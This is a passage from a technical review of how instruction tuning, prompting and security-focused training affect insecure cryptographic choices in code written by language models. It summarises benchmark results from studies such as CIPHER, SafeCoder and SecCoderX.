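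Among recent models the pattern has reversed, at least in absolute terms. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that in all seven model families, the newest flagship wrote a working and secure program on the first attempt more often than the oldest did. The share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's models also improved, but the share of their programs that worked rose about as fast as the share that were also secure. The share that worked but were insecure therefore barely changed, and was 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the benchmark, CWEval, is older than most of the models and its tasks may have been in their training data. Even so, these results don't suggest that a model's code becomes less secure overall as the model gets better at coding.

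### Recognising vulnerable code

Instruction tuning could also help indirectly, by making a model better at noticing insecure code. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Err Is Machine* with 772 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable and half their corrected versions. They compared the base versions of DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2 and Code Llama with instruction-tuned descendants, some of which other groups had trained. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the vulnerable functions and its accuracy on the corrected ones. Random guessing gives 50%.

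Instruction tuning made no substantial difference. StarCoder2 scored 54.5%, for example, and its tuned version StarChat2 scored 53.6%. After training directly on examples of vulnerable code, a smaller StarCoder2 did slightly better on a test set with unequal numbers of vulnerable and sound functions, but worse on a balanced one.

All 14 models in the study scored between 50% and 55%, so there was little ability for tuning to preserve or improve. The functions were also long, averaging 168 lines, and the correction was often a small check on a pointer or an array length. Recognising `hashlib.md5` next to the word "password" is much easier, and a model that fails on these functions could still do it.

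Other measures can make tuning look more useful than it is. Mou and colleagues report high F1 scores for vulnerability detection for most of their models, with Code Llama 7B Instruct at 93.6 and Llama 2 7B chat at 88.6. But 477 of the 531 programs in their test were vulnerable, and F1 doesn't count programs correctly classified as not vulnerable. A model that called every program vulnerable would score 94.6, the same as two of their models. Steenhoek and colleagues chose balanced accuracy to avoid this problem.

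### Preserved, with a small improvement

In these results, ordinary post-training comes closer to preserving a base model's insecure defaults than to amplifying them. The three sibling pairs make a large increase in insecure code on everyday tasks unlikely. Even at the upper ends of the intervals, tuning would have raised the rate by only 0.3 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 1.1 points for Qwen2.5, the latter about a quarter of Qwen's starting rate. A modest reduction is more likely, and for Granite it is fairly clear on this measure, though a single set of tasks can't show whether tuning removed the insecure defaults or only masked them.

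Fine-tuning could still worsen a base model's insecure defaults if the new training data are less secure than the code the model already writes. The CodeAlpaca result may be an example, and it fits the earlier argument that instruction tuning moves a model's rate of insecure code towards the rate in its training data.

None of these comparisons separately reports how often a base model and its tuned version use weak hashes or short keys. A tuned model could therefore use MD5 for passwords more often than its base model and still score better overall because it makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

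## Cryptographic choices in code written by released models

Several research groups have counted cryptographic errors separately from other weaknesses, but only in code written by released models. Their studies show which insecure defaults still reach users, and some of those defaults have changed considerably since 2023.

### The recurring errors

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) found ten kinds of cryptographic error in Java programs that GPT-4 wrote. Later studies look for much the same errors in other languages.

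Some cryptographic choices involve an initialisation vector, a value that an encryption mode mixes in at the start so that the same message encrypts differently each time. Others involve PBKDF2, a function that turns a password into a key by repeating a hash many times. An authentication tag is a short value, computed with a secret key, that shows whether anyone has changed a message.

| Error | Typical insecure choice | Why it matters |
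|---|---|---|
| Broken hash | MD5 or SHA-1 | Attackers can construct two inputs with the same hash |
| ECB mode | AES with ECB, or with no mode named in Java | Repeated blocks of text show up as repeated blocks of ciphertext |
| Constant initialisation vector | A fixed string in the source code | Messages that begin alike produce ciphertexts that begin alike |
| Constant salt | The same salt for every user | One table of precomputed guesses works against all users |
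| Short RSA key | 512 or 1024 bits instead of at least 2048 | An attacker with enough computing power can work out the private key |
| Low iteration count | PBKDF2 with 100 rounds | Each guess at a password costs the attacker very little |
| Ordinary random numbers | Python's `random`, or a seed taken from the clock | An attacker may be able to predict keys and login tokens |
| Hardcoded key or password | A secret written into the program | Anyone who sees the code has the secret |
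| Missing authentication | Encryption without a tag | An attacker can alter a message without the receiver noticing |

Missing authentication is not on Mousavi and colleagues' list. Whether a study counts it makes a large difference to the failure rate.

### The same Java tasks in 2023 and 2026

In September 2023, Mousavi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 48 tasks covering five Java security interfaces. GPT-4 attempted each task 30 times, and the prompts did not mention security. The researchers checked the cryptographic programs with CryptoGuard, a static analyser for Java, and then by hand, because CryptoGuard had found only 49% of the known errors in an earlier benchmark.

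About 62% of the programs that used Java's cryptography interface contained an error. The rate was about 3% for random numbers, 19% for hashing and 24% for public-key encryption, but every program for ordinary encryption or for storing keys had at least one error.

The encryption errors are partly due to a Java default. If code specifies AES without a mode, the Java library uses ECB, so the shortest line that works is insecure. A model can therefore produce this error without having learned to prefer ECB.

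Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, reused 12 functions from this task set, nine for cryptography and three for secure connections. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GPT-5.5 (with reasoning turned off). Each model attempted each of 36 task descriptions 30 times under each of 11 kinds of prompt, producing 23,760 programs in total.

When the prompt contained only the task, 58.5% of Llama's valid programs and 36.6% of GPT-5.5's contained an error. A program is valid if it compiles and uses the required interface. Mousavi and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 66% for GPT-4 on the same 12 functions.

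The improvement was uneven. Neither model made any detected error in public-key encryption or digital signatures. GPT-4 had made errors in more than half of its signature programs and sometimes chosen RSA keys of 512 or 1024 bits. The two models do not seem to choose short RSA keys by default, at least on these tasks.

Every valid program that Llama wrote for ordinary encryption, authentication codes or deriving a key from a password had an error. GPT-5.5 still had substantial trouble with deriving keys, storing keys and opening secure connections. These tasks involve more decisions than generating an RSA key, which depends mainly on one number. Deriving a key safely, for example, requires a random salt, enough iterations and a password that isn't in the source code.

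The format of the tasks may also have contributed. The prompt asked for a single Java class with a main function for testing, and the easiest way to give such a program a password is to write it in the source code. The same model might read the password from a configuration file in a larger project.

Lu and colleagues also instructed the models to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms. This lowered GPT-5.5's error rate by 18.9 percentage points but Llama's by only 5.2. Adding relevant documentation and example programs to the request lowered the rates by 22 to 33 points with the three better search methods. When the added material described the errors themselves, one author, who did all the reviewing, found none in 1,016 valid GPT-5.5 programs. This result is weaker evidence because the descriptions came from the same list used for grading. Nobody checked whether a second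 reviewer would have applied the list the same way.

### CIPHER and the effect of advice

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 150 Python tasks, each written in three versions, to compare requests with good, bad and no security advice. The insecure version included plausible bad advice, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. The neutral version asked for production-ready code without mentioning security. The secure version described good practice and ruled out known mistakes.

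Seven models each wrote five programs per prompt. GPT-4o then judged the programs, choosing from a list of 58 types of flaw and quoting the lines responsible. The table shows the share of programs with at least one flaw under the neutral request, and the change in percentage points with each kind of advice.

| Model | Neutral request | Change with insecure advice | Change with secure advice |
|---|---|---|---|
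| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7% | +9.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | +8.3 | −4.8 |
| Code Llama 7B Instruct | 71.3% | +13.2 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | −8.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 76.1% | +5.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | −7.8 | −7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| All seven | 74.2% | +2.7 | −2.5 |

Only the neutral column measures insecure defaults. The other two show that advice changed the total only slightly, with about five points between the worst advice and the best. Security instructions had a similarly small effect in *Broken by Default* (2026), lowering the vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%.

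Manolov and colleagues found that security advice often removed the flaw it named but left others. A model told to use a random initialisation vector might do so and still leave out authentication. A single flaw is enough for a program to fail, so the overall failure rate barely changes even when the advice works.

Bad advice sometimes led to fewer flawed programs than the neutral request did, by about eight points for both GPT-5.1 Codex and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Perhaps an obviously unsafe instruction makes some models more likely to write defensive code.

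The high rates partly reflect a demanding standard. The 58 flaw types include keeping a password in memory for too long and tying a program to one signature algorithm. The judge also counted a missing safeguard as a flaw, and authentication failures were the most common problem across the models. A program could therefore easily fail without making any of the older errors, such as using MD5 or a short key.

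Human reviewers checked 210 of the 15,750 programs and put the judge's accuracy at about 86%. One recurring mistake was to flag a hashing function because it offered SHA-384 and SHA-512 as well as the SHA-256 that the prompt had requested.

CIPHER's ranking of models is harder to trust than its finding about advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last and the much smaller Qwen2.5 Coder 7B came first, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the programs work. A longer and more complete program also gives the judge more to flag. Comparing the same model under different advice partly avoids this problem.

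### Two serious flaws in 56 Rust programs

Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) collected 240 Rust programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*. The programs used AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, two methods that encrypt and authenticate messages. Only 56 compiled, and an analyser they wrote for the study flagged 32 of these, or 57%.

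All 32 had the same fault, a call to `unwrap()` on a cryptographic operation, which stops the program if, for example, decryption fails. An attacker who can send the program damaged messages could therefore crash it, but the fault doesn't reveal any data.

Only two of the programs, both from Gemini, had a critical cryptographic flaw. One had a key written into the source code. The other reused a nonce, a number that a program should use only once with each key. Reuse can let an attacker learn about the messages or forge new ones. The analyser found no weak random-number generators. It may have missed some flaws, since it caught only 14 of 18 known ones in a validation test.

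The low number of critical flaws doesn't mean that models have better defaults in Rust. The prompts named the encryption method and the library, so the models never had to choose between ECB and something safer. Three of the four prompt styles also brought up security in some way. The models ran at temperature 0, where repeated attempts at one prompt can be nearly identical, so the 56 programs probably amount to fewer than 56 independent tests.

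CodeQL raised two warnings about the 56 programs, both false. The code had created an array of zeros and then filled it with secure random bytes, but CodeQL reported the zeros as a hardcoded value. A study that relied on CodeQL alone and discarded its false alarms would have reported no flaws.

### From broken hashes to unsuitable ones

In 2023, GPT-4 still used MD5 or SHA-1 in some of its hashing programs. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found no MD5 in 567 Python snippets from seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Google Gemini. But many snippets hashed passwords with plain SHA-256, which is too fast to protect them well against guessing, and many left out the salt unless the prompt asked for one.

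The comparison appeared in May 2026, but most of these tools date from about 2024. The prompts also influenced the result, because all of those aimed at password handling asked for hashing and some named bcrypt. The snippets therefore show which hash the tools used when asked for one. On other tasks they often skipped hashing, and Morkonda and colleagues counted 210 cases of poorly protected credentials, mostly plain-text passwords.

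*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports the same preference for SHA-256 over slower methods such as PBKDF2. In one example, GPT-4.1 wrote a Python login that combined the password with a salt and hashed the result once with SHA-256. Even with the salt, an attacker needs little computation to test each guess.

In a JavaScript program for another task, GPT-4.1 used PBKDF2 with 10,000 iterations. This passes the minimum of 1,000 that Mousavi and colleagues used, but a grader that required more than 10,000 would reject it. As plain SHA-256 becomes less common, whether password hashing is graded as secure will depend more on these minimums than on which algorithm the code uses.

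Newer coding products often use safer password hashing. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh et al., 2026) examined authentication code that Google Antigravity, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex generated from several kinds of prompt. Most of the programs used a deliberately slow password hash such as PBKDF2, scrypt or Argon2, but one Copilot program used plain SHA.

Many relied on Werkzeug, a Python web library with built-in password hashing. Its defaults make code safer, unlike Java's default to ECB. A model that has learned to call Werkzeug's hashing function produces code that uses a salt and a slow hash without having to specify either.

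### Model code and human code

The best results for password hashing come from *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026), which compared code from nine open-weight models with Stack Overflow answers. All 41 of the models' password-hashing programs, in Python, JavaScript and Go, used a strong password hash, and none used MD5 or SHA-1. The models were asked directly for password hashing, which is easier than building a login page where the hash is one detail among many, so newer models may not entirely explain the difference from Morkonda and colleagues' results.

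Rashidi's wider comparison covered 31 security-related tasks, with 411 programs from models and 117 snippets from people. The security score for each was

score = (secure patterns present / secure patterns checked) − (insecure patterns present / insecure patterns checked).

On a scale from −1 to 1, models averaged 0.40 and people 0.12. Many of the tasks, such as building database queries or handling uploaded files, had little to do with cryptography, so the scores don't measure cryptographic skill.

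Of the six human answers on password hashing, one (17%) used a strong method and one (17%) used MD5 or SHA-1. The answer that Rashidi prints in full uses a fast general-purpose hash, and Rashidi notes that popular answers may predate current advice. Comparing today's models with an archive is a fair test against code a programmer might copy, but a poor test against code programmers write now.

Hardcoded secrets were the main exception to the models' lead over human programs. Rashidi found a hardcoded application secret in 36% of the relevant model programs and in none of the human ones. For secret keys that protect login sessions, the figures were 50% and zero.

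Much of this difference probably comes from length. The models' programs averaged about 50 lines of code, and the human answers about 14. A short answer can leave both the secret and the safeguards to the reader, which lowers its score for secure patterns but keeps it free of hardcoded secrets. Rashidi asked the models for a complete solution, so they had to fill in every value. Some of the secrets were placeholders like `your-secret-key`, which are harmless only if the user replaces them.

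Morkonda and colleagues also found 82 hardcoded credentials. The number ranged from 24 for Gemini to none for Amazon's CodeWhisperer on the same 81 prompts. CodeWhisperer wrote some of the longest snippets, so longer snippets don't necessarily contain hardcoded credentials.

### Why the failure rates differ

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a much lower failure rate for cryptography. On tasks designed to expose broken or risky algorithms (CWE-327), models passed 87% of the time on average. The pass rate rose until about late 2024 and has been flat since. Veracode sells security-testing tools, so it benefits when AI-generated code looks unsafe, but that wouldn't explain a result this favourable.

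Each model filled in the missing part of a function in 20 cryptography tasks, five in each of four languages. Veracode's own scanner then checked the code. Veracode didn't test whether the functions worked, but its staff checked a small sample and found it extremely rare for code to be secure only because it did nothing.

| Study | What the models wrote | What counted as a failure | Share that failed |
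|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Part of one function, in four languages | A broken or risky algorithm | About 13% |
| Lu, Spero and colleagues | Whole Java programs | Any of 13 errors | 36.6% and 58.5% |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Whole Rust programs with a named method | A breach of any of nine rules | 57% (critical flaws 3.6%) |
| Manolov and colleagues | Python code from a neutral request | Any of 58 types of flaw | 54% to 90% |

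The number of decisions in a task explains much of the range. Suppose a model gets each security decision right 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. It then fails a task with n decisions at a rate of 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five decisions and 65% for ten. The same model could therefore do well on Veracode's tasks and badly on CIPHER's.

The detectors also check for different flaws. A check for CWE-327 need not flag a hardcoded key, which has its own CWE number, or an encrypted message without authentication. Mousavi and colleagues' list accepts CBC as an alternative to ECB, although CBC provides no authentication. CIPHER's judge would fail a program that used CBC without a separate authentication tag.

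The programming language affects a model's cryptographic choices mainly through the available libraries. Java's cryptography interface is old and has an unsafe default, while the two Rust libraries offer only authenticated encryption. Each study also used its own tasks and models, so nobody can yet say how much of the difference between the Java and Rust results comes from the language itself.

Together, the results suggest that recent large models seldom choose a broken algorithm when the task is simple, and more often mishandle the keys, salts and authentication around a sound one. Smaller open models may do worse. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built matched program pairs around ten such errors and found that five open models made the secure choice in only 46% to 64% of programs.

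### Where a shared error comes from

All of these studies tested finished models, so an error that many models share may come from their base models, their tuning data or both. Mousavi and colleagues favour the base model as the explanation for GPT-4's errors, noting that its 62% error rate is close to the 64% that an earlier study found in Java projects on GitHub.

The first number is the share of programs with at least one error, and the second is the share of individual uses of the cryptography interface that were wrong, so the two aren't directly comparable. All the kinds of error GPT-4 made are also common in published software, which is better evidence that it inherited them from pretraining. But its tuning data could contain the same errors, since the people or models that wrote its example answers learned from much the same code.

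Similar failures in models from different companies don't show whether the failures come from pretraining or post-training either. Authentication problems were the most common kind CIPHER found across seven models from six developers. Training on the same public code could cause this, but so could tuning on other models' answers, or a judge that readily flags missing authentication.

Post-training could plausibly make hardcoded secrets more common, because instruction tuning encourages complete answers that run immediately, and Rashidi attributes hardcoded secrets to this push for completeness. But Mousavi and colleagues describe constant keys as one of the most common errors in GitHub repositories, so a base model could write them just as often.

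The causes of the improvements are equally hard to trace. MD5 and short RSA keys may have become rarer because newer public code contains fewer of them, because developers chose better tuning examples, or because products filter their output. In a similar case, Morkonda and colleagues suspect that Amazon restricted CodeWhisperer's output, since it never turned on a risky debugging mode that the other tools often used. The base version of Code Llama 7B is public, so researchers could run CIPHER's neutral tasks on the base and Instruct versions to see which errors were there before tuning.

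## Training experiments that set out to remove insecure habits

Ordinary post-training does little to favor secure programs over insecure ones that work just as well. Several research groups have tried to change this, either by marking the insecure parts of example programs or by rewarding code that avoids them. Much of this work builds on SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*.

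### Two versions of the same program

SafeCoder trains on pairs of programs that do the same job, one securely and one insecurely. In He and colleagues' own example, the request is for a Python function that generates an RSA key. The two answers differ in a single number:

```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)
```

In the data that He and colleagues collected, only about 9% of a program's tokens fall within the changed parts. To train on those parts alone, SafeCoder compares the two versions and gives each token a mask value m, which is 1 where the versions differ and 0 everywhere else. It then minimises two losses:

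L_sec = −Σ mₜ · log P(sₜ | request, earlier tokens)

L_vul = −Σ mₜ · log(1 − P(vₜ | request, earlier tokens))

Here s is the secure program's tokens and v is the insecure program's. The first loss falls as the secure tokens become more probable, and the second falls as the insecure tokens become less probable.

Suppose each key length is one token, and the model writes 2048 50% of the time, 1024 30% of the time and 4096 20% of the time. The first loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the second is −log(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.36. If training moved the 30% from 1024 to 4096, the first loss would stay the same, even though the model would no longer write short keys. The second loss would drop to zero, because it decreases with any move away from 1024, including to a secure length that is not in the example.

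Training on these pairs alone could damage the model's general ability, so SafeCoder mixes them with ordinary instruction data. Each training step draws an example from one of the two sets and applies the loss for that set. The security training therefore happens during instruction tuning and starts from a base model.

He and colleagues found the pairs by searching more than 145 million changes to public GitHub projects. A keyword filter left about 150,000 that looked like security fixes. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of these, and for 1,211 it gave warnings before the change but not after. Balancing and cleaning reduced the set to 465 pairs, covering 23 CWE entries in six languages. GPT-4 wrote a request for each pair and was told not to mention security.

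The other training pairs came from SVEN, a 2023 method by He and Vechev that had already introduced training on security-related tokens. SVEN kept the model's parameters fixed and learned a short series of vectors that steered the model's output. It used a KL penalty to keep the rest of the program close to what the original model would have written. When He and colleagues adapted SVEN to instruction tuning, a heavier penalty preserved more coding ability but reduced the security gain. SafeCoder did well on both measures.

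### Six models and a control arm

He and colleagues tuned each of six base models twice, once on ordinary instruction data alone and once with SafeCoder's pairs added. They then gave every version 60 unfinished programs, each designed to invite one particular weakness, and sampled 100 completions of each program. They discarded code that did not parse or compile and used CodeQL to check the rest for the intended weakness.

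| Model | Secure rate, base | Secure rate, ordinary tuning | Secure rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder 3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
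| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

The average secure rate was 59% for the base models and 91% with SafeCoder. HumanEval scores were one to three points lower with SafeCoder than with ordinary tuning.

The ordinary-tuning column is also direct evidence of what normal post-training does. He and colleagues correctly stress that these models remained highly insecure, but the secure rate rose in all six pairs, by 2.8 to 9.6 points. About six points of SafeCoder's 32-point gain would therefore have come from instruction tuning alone. The rise agrees with the small improvement in the sibling pairs that Munir and colleagues tested.

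Removing the masks from the two losses, so that the model trained on every token of both programs, lowered the secure rate from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder 1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2. Removing the loss on insecure tokens lowered it to 87.0% and 79.0%, respectively.

This test favoured SafeCoder because the tasks covered the same combinations of weakness and language as the training pairs, and CodeQL both verified the newly collected pairs and graded the results. HumanEval measures whether code works, but on a different set of tasks, so these figures do not show how often a program was both functional and secure. Later re-tests that checked both properties of the same program were much less favourable.

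### Eight cryptographic tasks

He and colleagues also published results for each task for StarCoder 1B, the smallest model. Eight of the tasks involve cryptographic choices. One concerns TLS, the protocol that protects web connections and is insecure in its older versions. The table gives the secure rate for each task.

| Task | Base | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an RSA key size (Python) | 85% | 83% | 100% |
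| Generate an RSA private key (Go) | 74% | 54% | 24% |
| Generate an RSA key pair (Java) | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Match a certificate with a known hash (Python) | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Hash a password (Python) | 30% | 97% | 3% |
| Hash a password using a library (JavaScript) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Set the minimum TLS version (Go) | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Generate a random integer as a password (JavaScript) | 93% | 0% | 29% |
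| Average | 75% | 67% | 57% |

This model's secure rate rose from 56% to 92% over all 60 tasks but fell from 75% to 57% on these eight. In Python, the model did learn from the RSA example, but in Go it used short RSA keys more often after SafeCoder than before any tuning, and in Java it always used them.

Ordinary tuning also changed individual habits a lot. It nearly eliminated insecure password hashing in Python, but it made short RSA keys in Java and weak random numbers in JavaScript universal. A seven-point rise in the average can therefore hide both insecure defaults that tuning removed and others that it amplified.

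The model's low score on password hashing probably reflects its training pairs. He and colleagues also trained a version on SVEN's pairs without the 465 new ones, and it hashed passwords securely 93% of the time. The new pairs included 23 Python examples of weak cryptographic algorithms. If many of those replaced MD5 with SHA-256, the model would have learned to choose SHA-256, which CodeQL accepts for a certificate but rejects for a password. That habit would explain why it scored 100% on the Python certificate task and 3% on the Python password task. Reading the generated programs would show whether it did use SHA-256 for both.

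Only seven of the 465 pairs concerned inadequate encryption strength, the weakness relevant to RSA keys: three in Python, three in Go and one in Java. Even so, adding the new pairs seems to have made the model worse at writing RSA keys in Go. It wrote a secure key 81% of the time without them and 24% of the time with them. With 100 samples per task, sampling chance can't explain a drop that large, but StarCoder 1B is a very small model, and a second training run might give different figures.

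### Training on fixed code

A simpler approach is to train the model on code that programmers have repaired. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) collected 4,900 security fixes from 580 open-source C and C++ projects. They trained CodeGen2 7B and Code Llama 7B on the repaired code, without insecure versions for contrast. They used LoRA and IA3, which leave the original parameters fixed and train a small number of additional ones.

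Each version then completed 26 tasks in C and 26 in C++, with 30 attempts at each. The largest gain in C was 6.4 points, for CodeGen2, whose secure rate rose from 56.0% to 62.4%. The largest gain in C++ was 5.4 points, for Code Llama, from 59.7% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues tested 32 combinations of two models, two training methods, two languages and four ways of splitting the training code, and the secure rate fell in eight of them.

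The secure rate covers only code that compiled, which makes the C++ result look better than it is. Before training, 643 of Code Llama's 780 attempts compiled; after training, 527 did. The number that compiled and had no detected weakness fell from 384 to 343. For CodeGen2 in C, that number rose from 403 to 444.

Training on the blocks of code around a fix worked best, raising the secure rate by an average of about 2.2 points. Training on entire functions raised it by about 1.6 points, and training on whole files by only about half a point, probably because much of the text in a file was irrelevant to the fix. Training on only the changed lines was the most selective version and helped least, with an average gain of about 0.2 points. Without the surrounding code, the model may not learn when the change is needed. SafeCoder's masks also exclude irrelevant text, but they let the model see the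 surrounding program.

### Writing the examples with another model

Much the same group later used generated fixes instead of real ones. For *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) gave MITRE's descriptions of 44 weaknesses to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked for example programs. They kept only programs on which two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, gave the same verdict. This left one set of 856 pairs of insecure and repaired programs, and another of 15,600 secure programs with no insecure counterparts.

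The table shows results for training on the larger set. The secure rate comes from 93 tasks graded by CodeQL, and the functional-and-secure rate comes from CWEval, which tests each program by running it.

| Base model | Secure rate before | Secure rate after | Functional and secure before | Functional and secure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 47.6% | 69.8% | 8.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 66.4% | 12.5% | 18.3% |
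| StarCoder 1B | 55.4% | 67.5% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| CodeGen2 7B | 48.8% | 57.0% | 7.4% | 7.5% |

All four models' secure rates rose, but only the first two improved much in the share of programs that both worked and passed CWEval's security tests. CodeGen2's secure rate rose by eight points, while that share hardly changed. CWEval describes its tasks in detail, and a weak model may fail them regardless of its security habits.

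Code Llama's improvement is hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a version given only ordinary tuning. Its HumanEval score also rose, from 25.5% to 35.6%, so it had become better at programming in general. In He and colleagues' experiment, ordinary instruction tuning alone raised the same model's secure rate by almost ten points. Some of the 22-point improvement here probably has the same cause.

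Li and colleagues also tested whether the insecure halves of the pairs were useful. When they cut the larger set of secure programs to 865, about the size of the paired set, the two sets gave similar secure rates. Code Llama scored 61.9% with secure programs alone and 64.4% with pairs, while StarCoder scored 66.2% and 63.4%. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found a clear benefit from penalising insecure tokens. Li and colleagues' comparison is less controlled, however, because the small set of secure programs covered more weaknesses than the pairs did. Training on pairs also lowered the weaker models' HumanEval scores, from 15.3% to 8.1% for CodeGen2 and from 11.7% to 6.7% for StarCoder.

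### Side effects in larger models

Those experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* extends the approach to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately for Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, using only 54 secure examples per language.

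Fine-tuning reduced the number of programs with a detected weakness by 63% to 68%, averaged over the four languages. The best prompting method, in which the model first wrote its own security instructions, reduced it by 40% to 54%. The average reduction from fine-tuning was 87% in Go and 80% in Python, but 51% in JavaScript and 41% in Java. Before tuning, 87% of GPT-4.1's Java programs had at least one weakness, so its 39% reduction would still leave about 53% with one.

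Each model was tested on ten tasks in each of four languages, making 40 combinations. Fine-tuning removed every original weakness without adding another in 11 combinations for the DeepSeek model and 15 for each of the others. It introduced new kinds of weakness in three to six combinations per model. Prompting the same models did so more often, in five to 13 combinations.

A model can introduce new weaknesses while trying to fix an old one. For example, it may clean up a user's input with a text-matching pattern that takes extremely long on certain inputs, which an attacker can exploit to stall the program. The new weaknesses that appeared with fine-tuning included poor input checking and missing limits on how often a user can call a function. Counting only the original weakness would miss all of these.

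The large reductions are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new tasks, because the training examples were secure completions of the same ten unfinished programs that the researchers used for testing. A model could therefore do well by remembering the right answer to each. Given this overlap, it is more surprising that so many weaknesses persisted in Java than that Python improved.

Whether the repaired programs still worked depended on the model, language and method. GPT-6 Sol wrote unit tests for the original and revised programs. Pass rates mostly stayed fairly high, and the declines were most noticeable in Go.

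### Rewarding secure code

Unlike the methods so far, which show a model what to write, reinforcement learning needs a fast way to judge the security of code the model writes itself. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents SecCoderX, a method that uses a separately trained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. Given a program and the name of a weakness, the judge reasons about whether the weakness is present and outputs yes or no.

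They then wrote 24,000 programming requests likely to draw out one of 24 weaknesses, in five languages. The model in training makes ten attempts at each request. Every attempt receives the reward

r = f + v + l + v · l · (1 + a)

where f is 1 if the answer is correctly formatted, and v is 2 if the judge finds the code free of the weakness and 0 if not. The other two terms compare the attempt with the model's answer before training. The length term l is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The last term, a, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs are in structure.

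If a login function uses MD5, leaving it unchanged receives a reward of 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, provided the judge detects the weakness. Replacing the hash with bcrypt barely changes the structure, so a is close to 1 and the reward is close to 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8. An empty program contains no weak hash, but its reward is 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. Secure programs therefore receive a higher reward than insecure ones, whereas equal rewards would leave a model's habits unchanged under the formula for penalised reinforcement learning.

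This training uses similarity to the old answer, rather than unit tests, as a proxy for working code. This saves the effort of writing tests but also discourages the model from fixing any bugs in the old answer. Averaged over four collections of labelled programs, the judge caught 81% of the vulnerable ones, and about 41% of its warnings were wrong.

Wu and colleagues started from three models that already followed instructions. They tested the models on CyberSecEval and CWEval and averaged the results. The combined score below gives a program credit for the part of the task it performs, but only if the program is secure.

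| Starting model | Secure rate | Function score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B Instruct | 44.0% → 49.0% | 39.4% → 41.8% | 20.0% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B Instruct | 47.6% → 55.4% | 52.4% → 51.0% | 28.4% → 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | 47.6% → 54.0% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% |

Wu and colleagues report that the combined score improved by about 10%, which is a relative figure and amounts to between 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The models kept nearly all their ability to write working code, and all three scored two to three points higher on an extended version of HumanEval.

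The gains are less certain on CWEval, where each model attempted 119 tasks once. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B went from 40 secure programs to 46, and Code Llama went from 28 to 29, though its combined score fell slightly. Combined scores on CyberSecEval rose by three to five points, but another language model judged whether the code worked as intended.

Without the security term in the reward, reinforcement learning had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's insecure habits. Its secure rate was about 48.1%, compared with 47.6% before training. Without the structural comparison, the secure rate was two points higher than with the full reward, but the function score was more than five points lower. The combined score was half a point higher, so keeping close to the old program was not clearly worthwhile on this measure.

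### Training on security reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can cover a whole coding task without addressing security. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) describe how QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, wrote a function that greets a user on a web page. Its reasoning covered only how to produce the greeting, and its code inserted the username without making it safe to display. When they told the model to write secure code, it stripped the spaces around the name, which does not stop an attacker from inserting a script.

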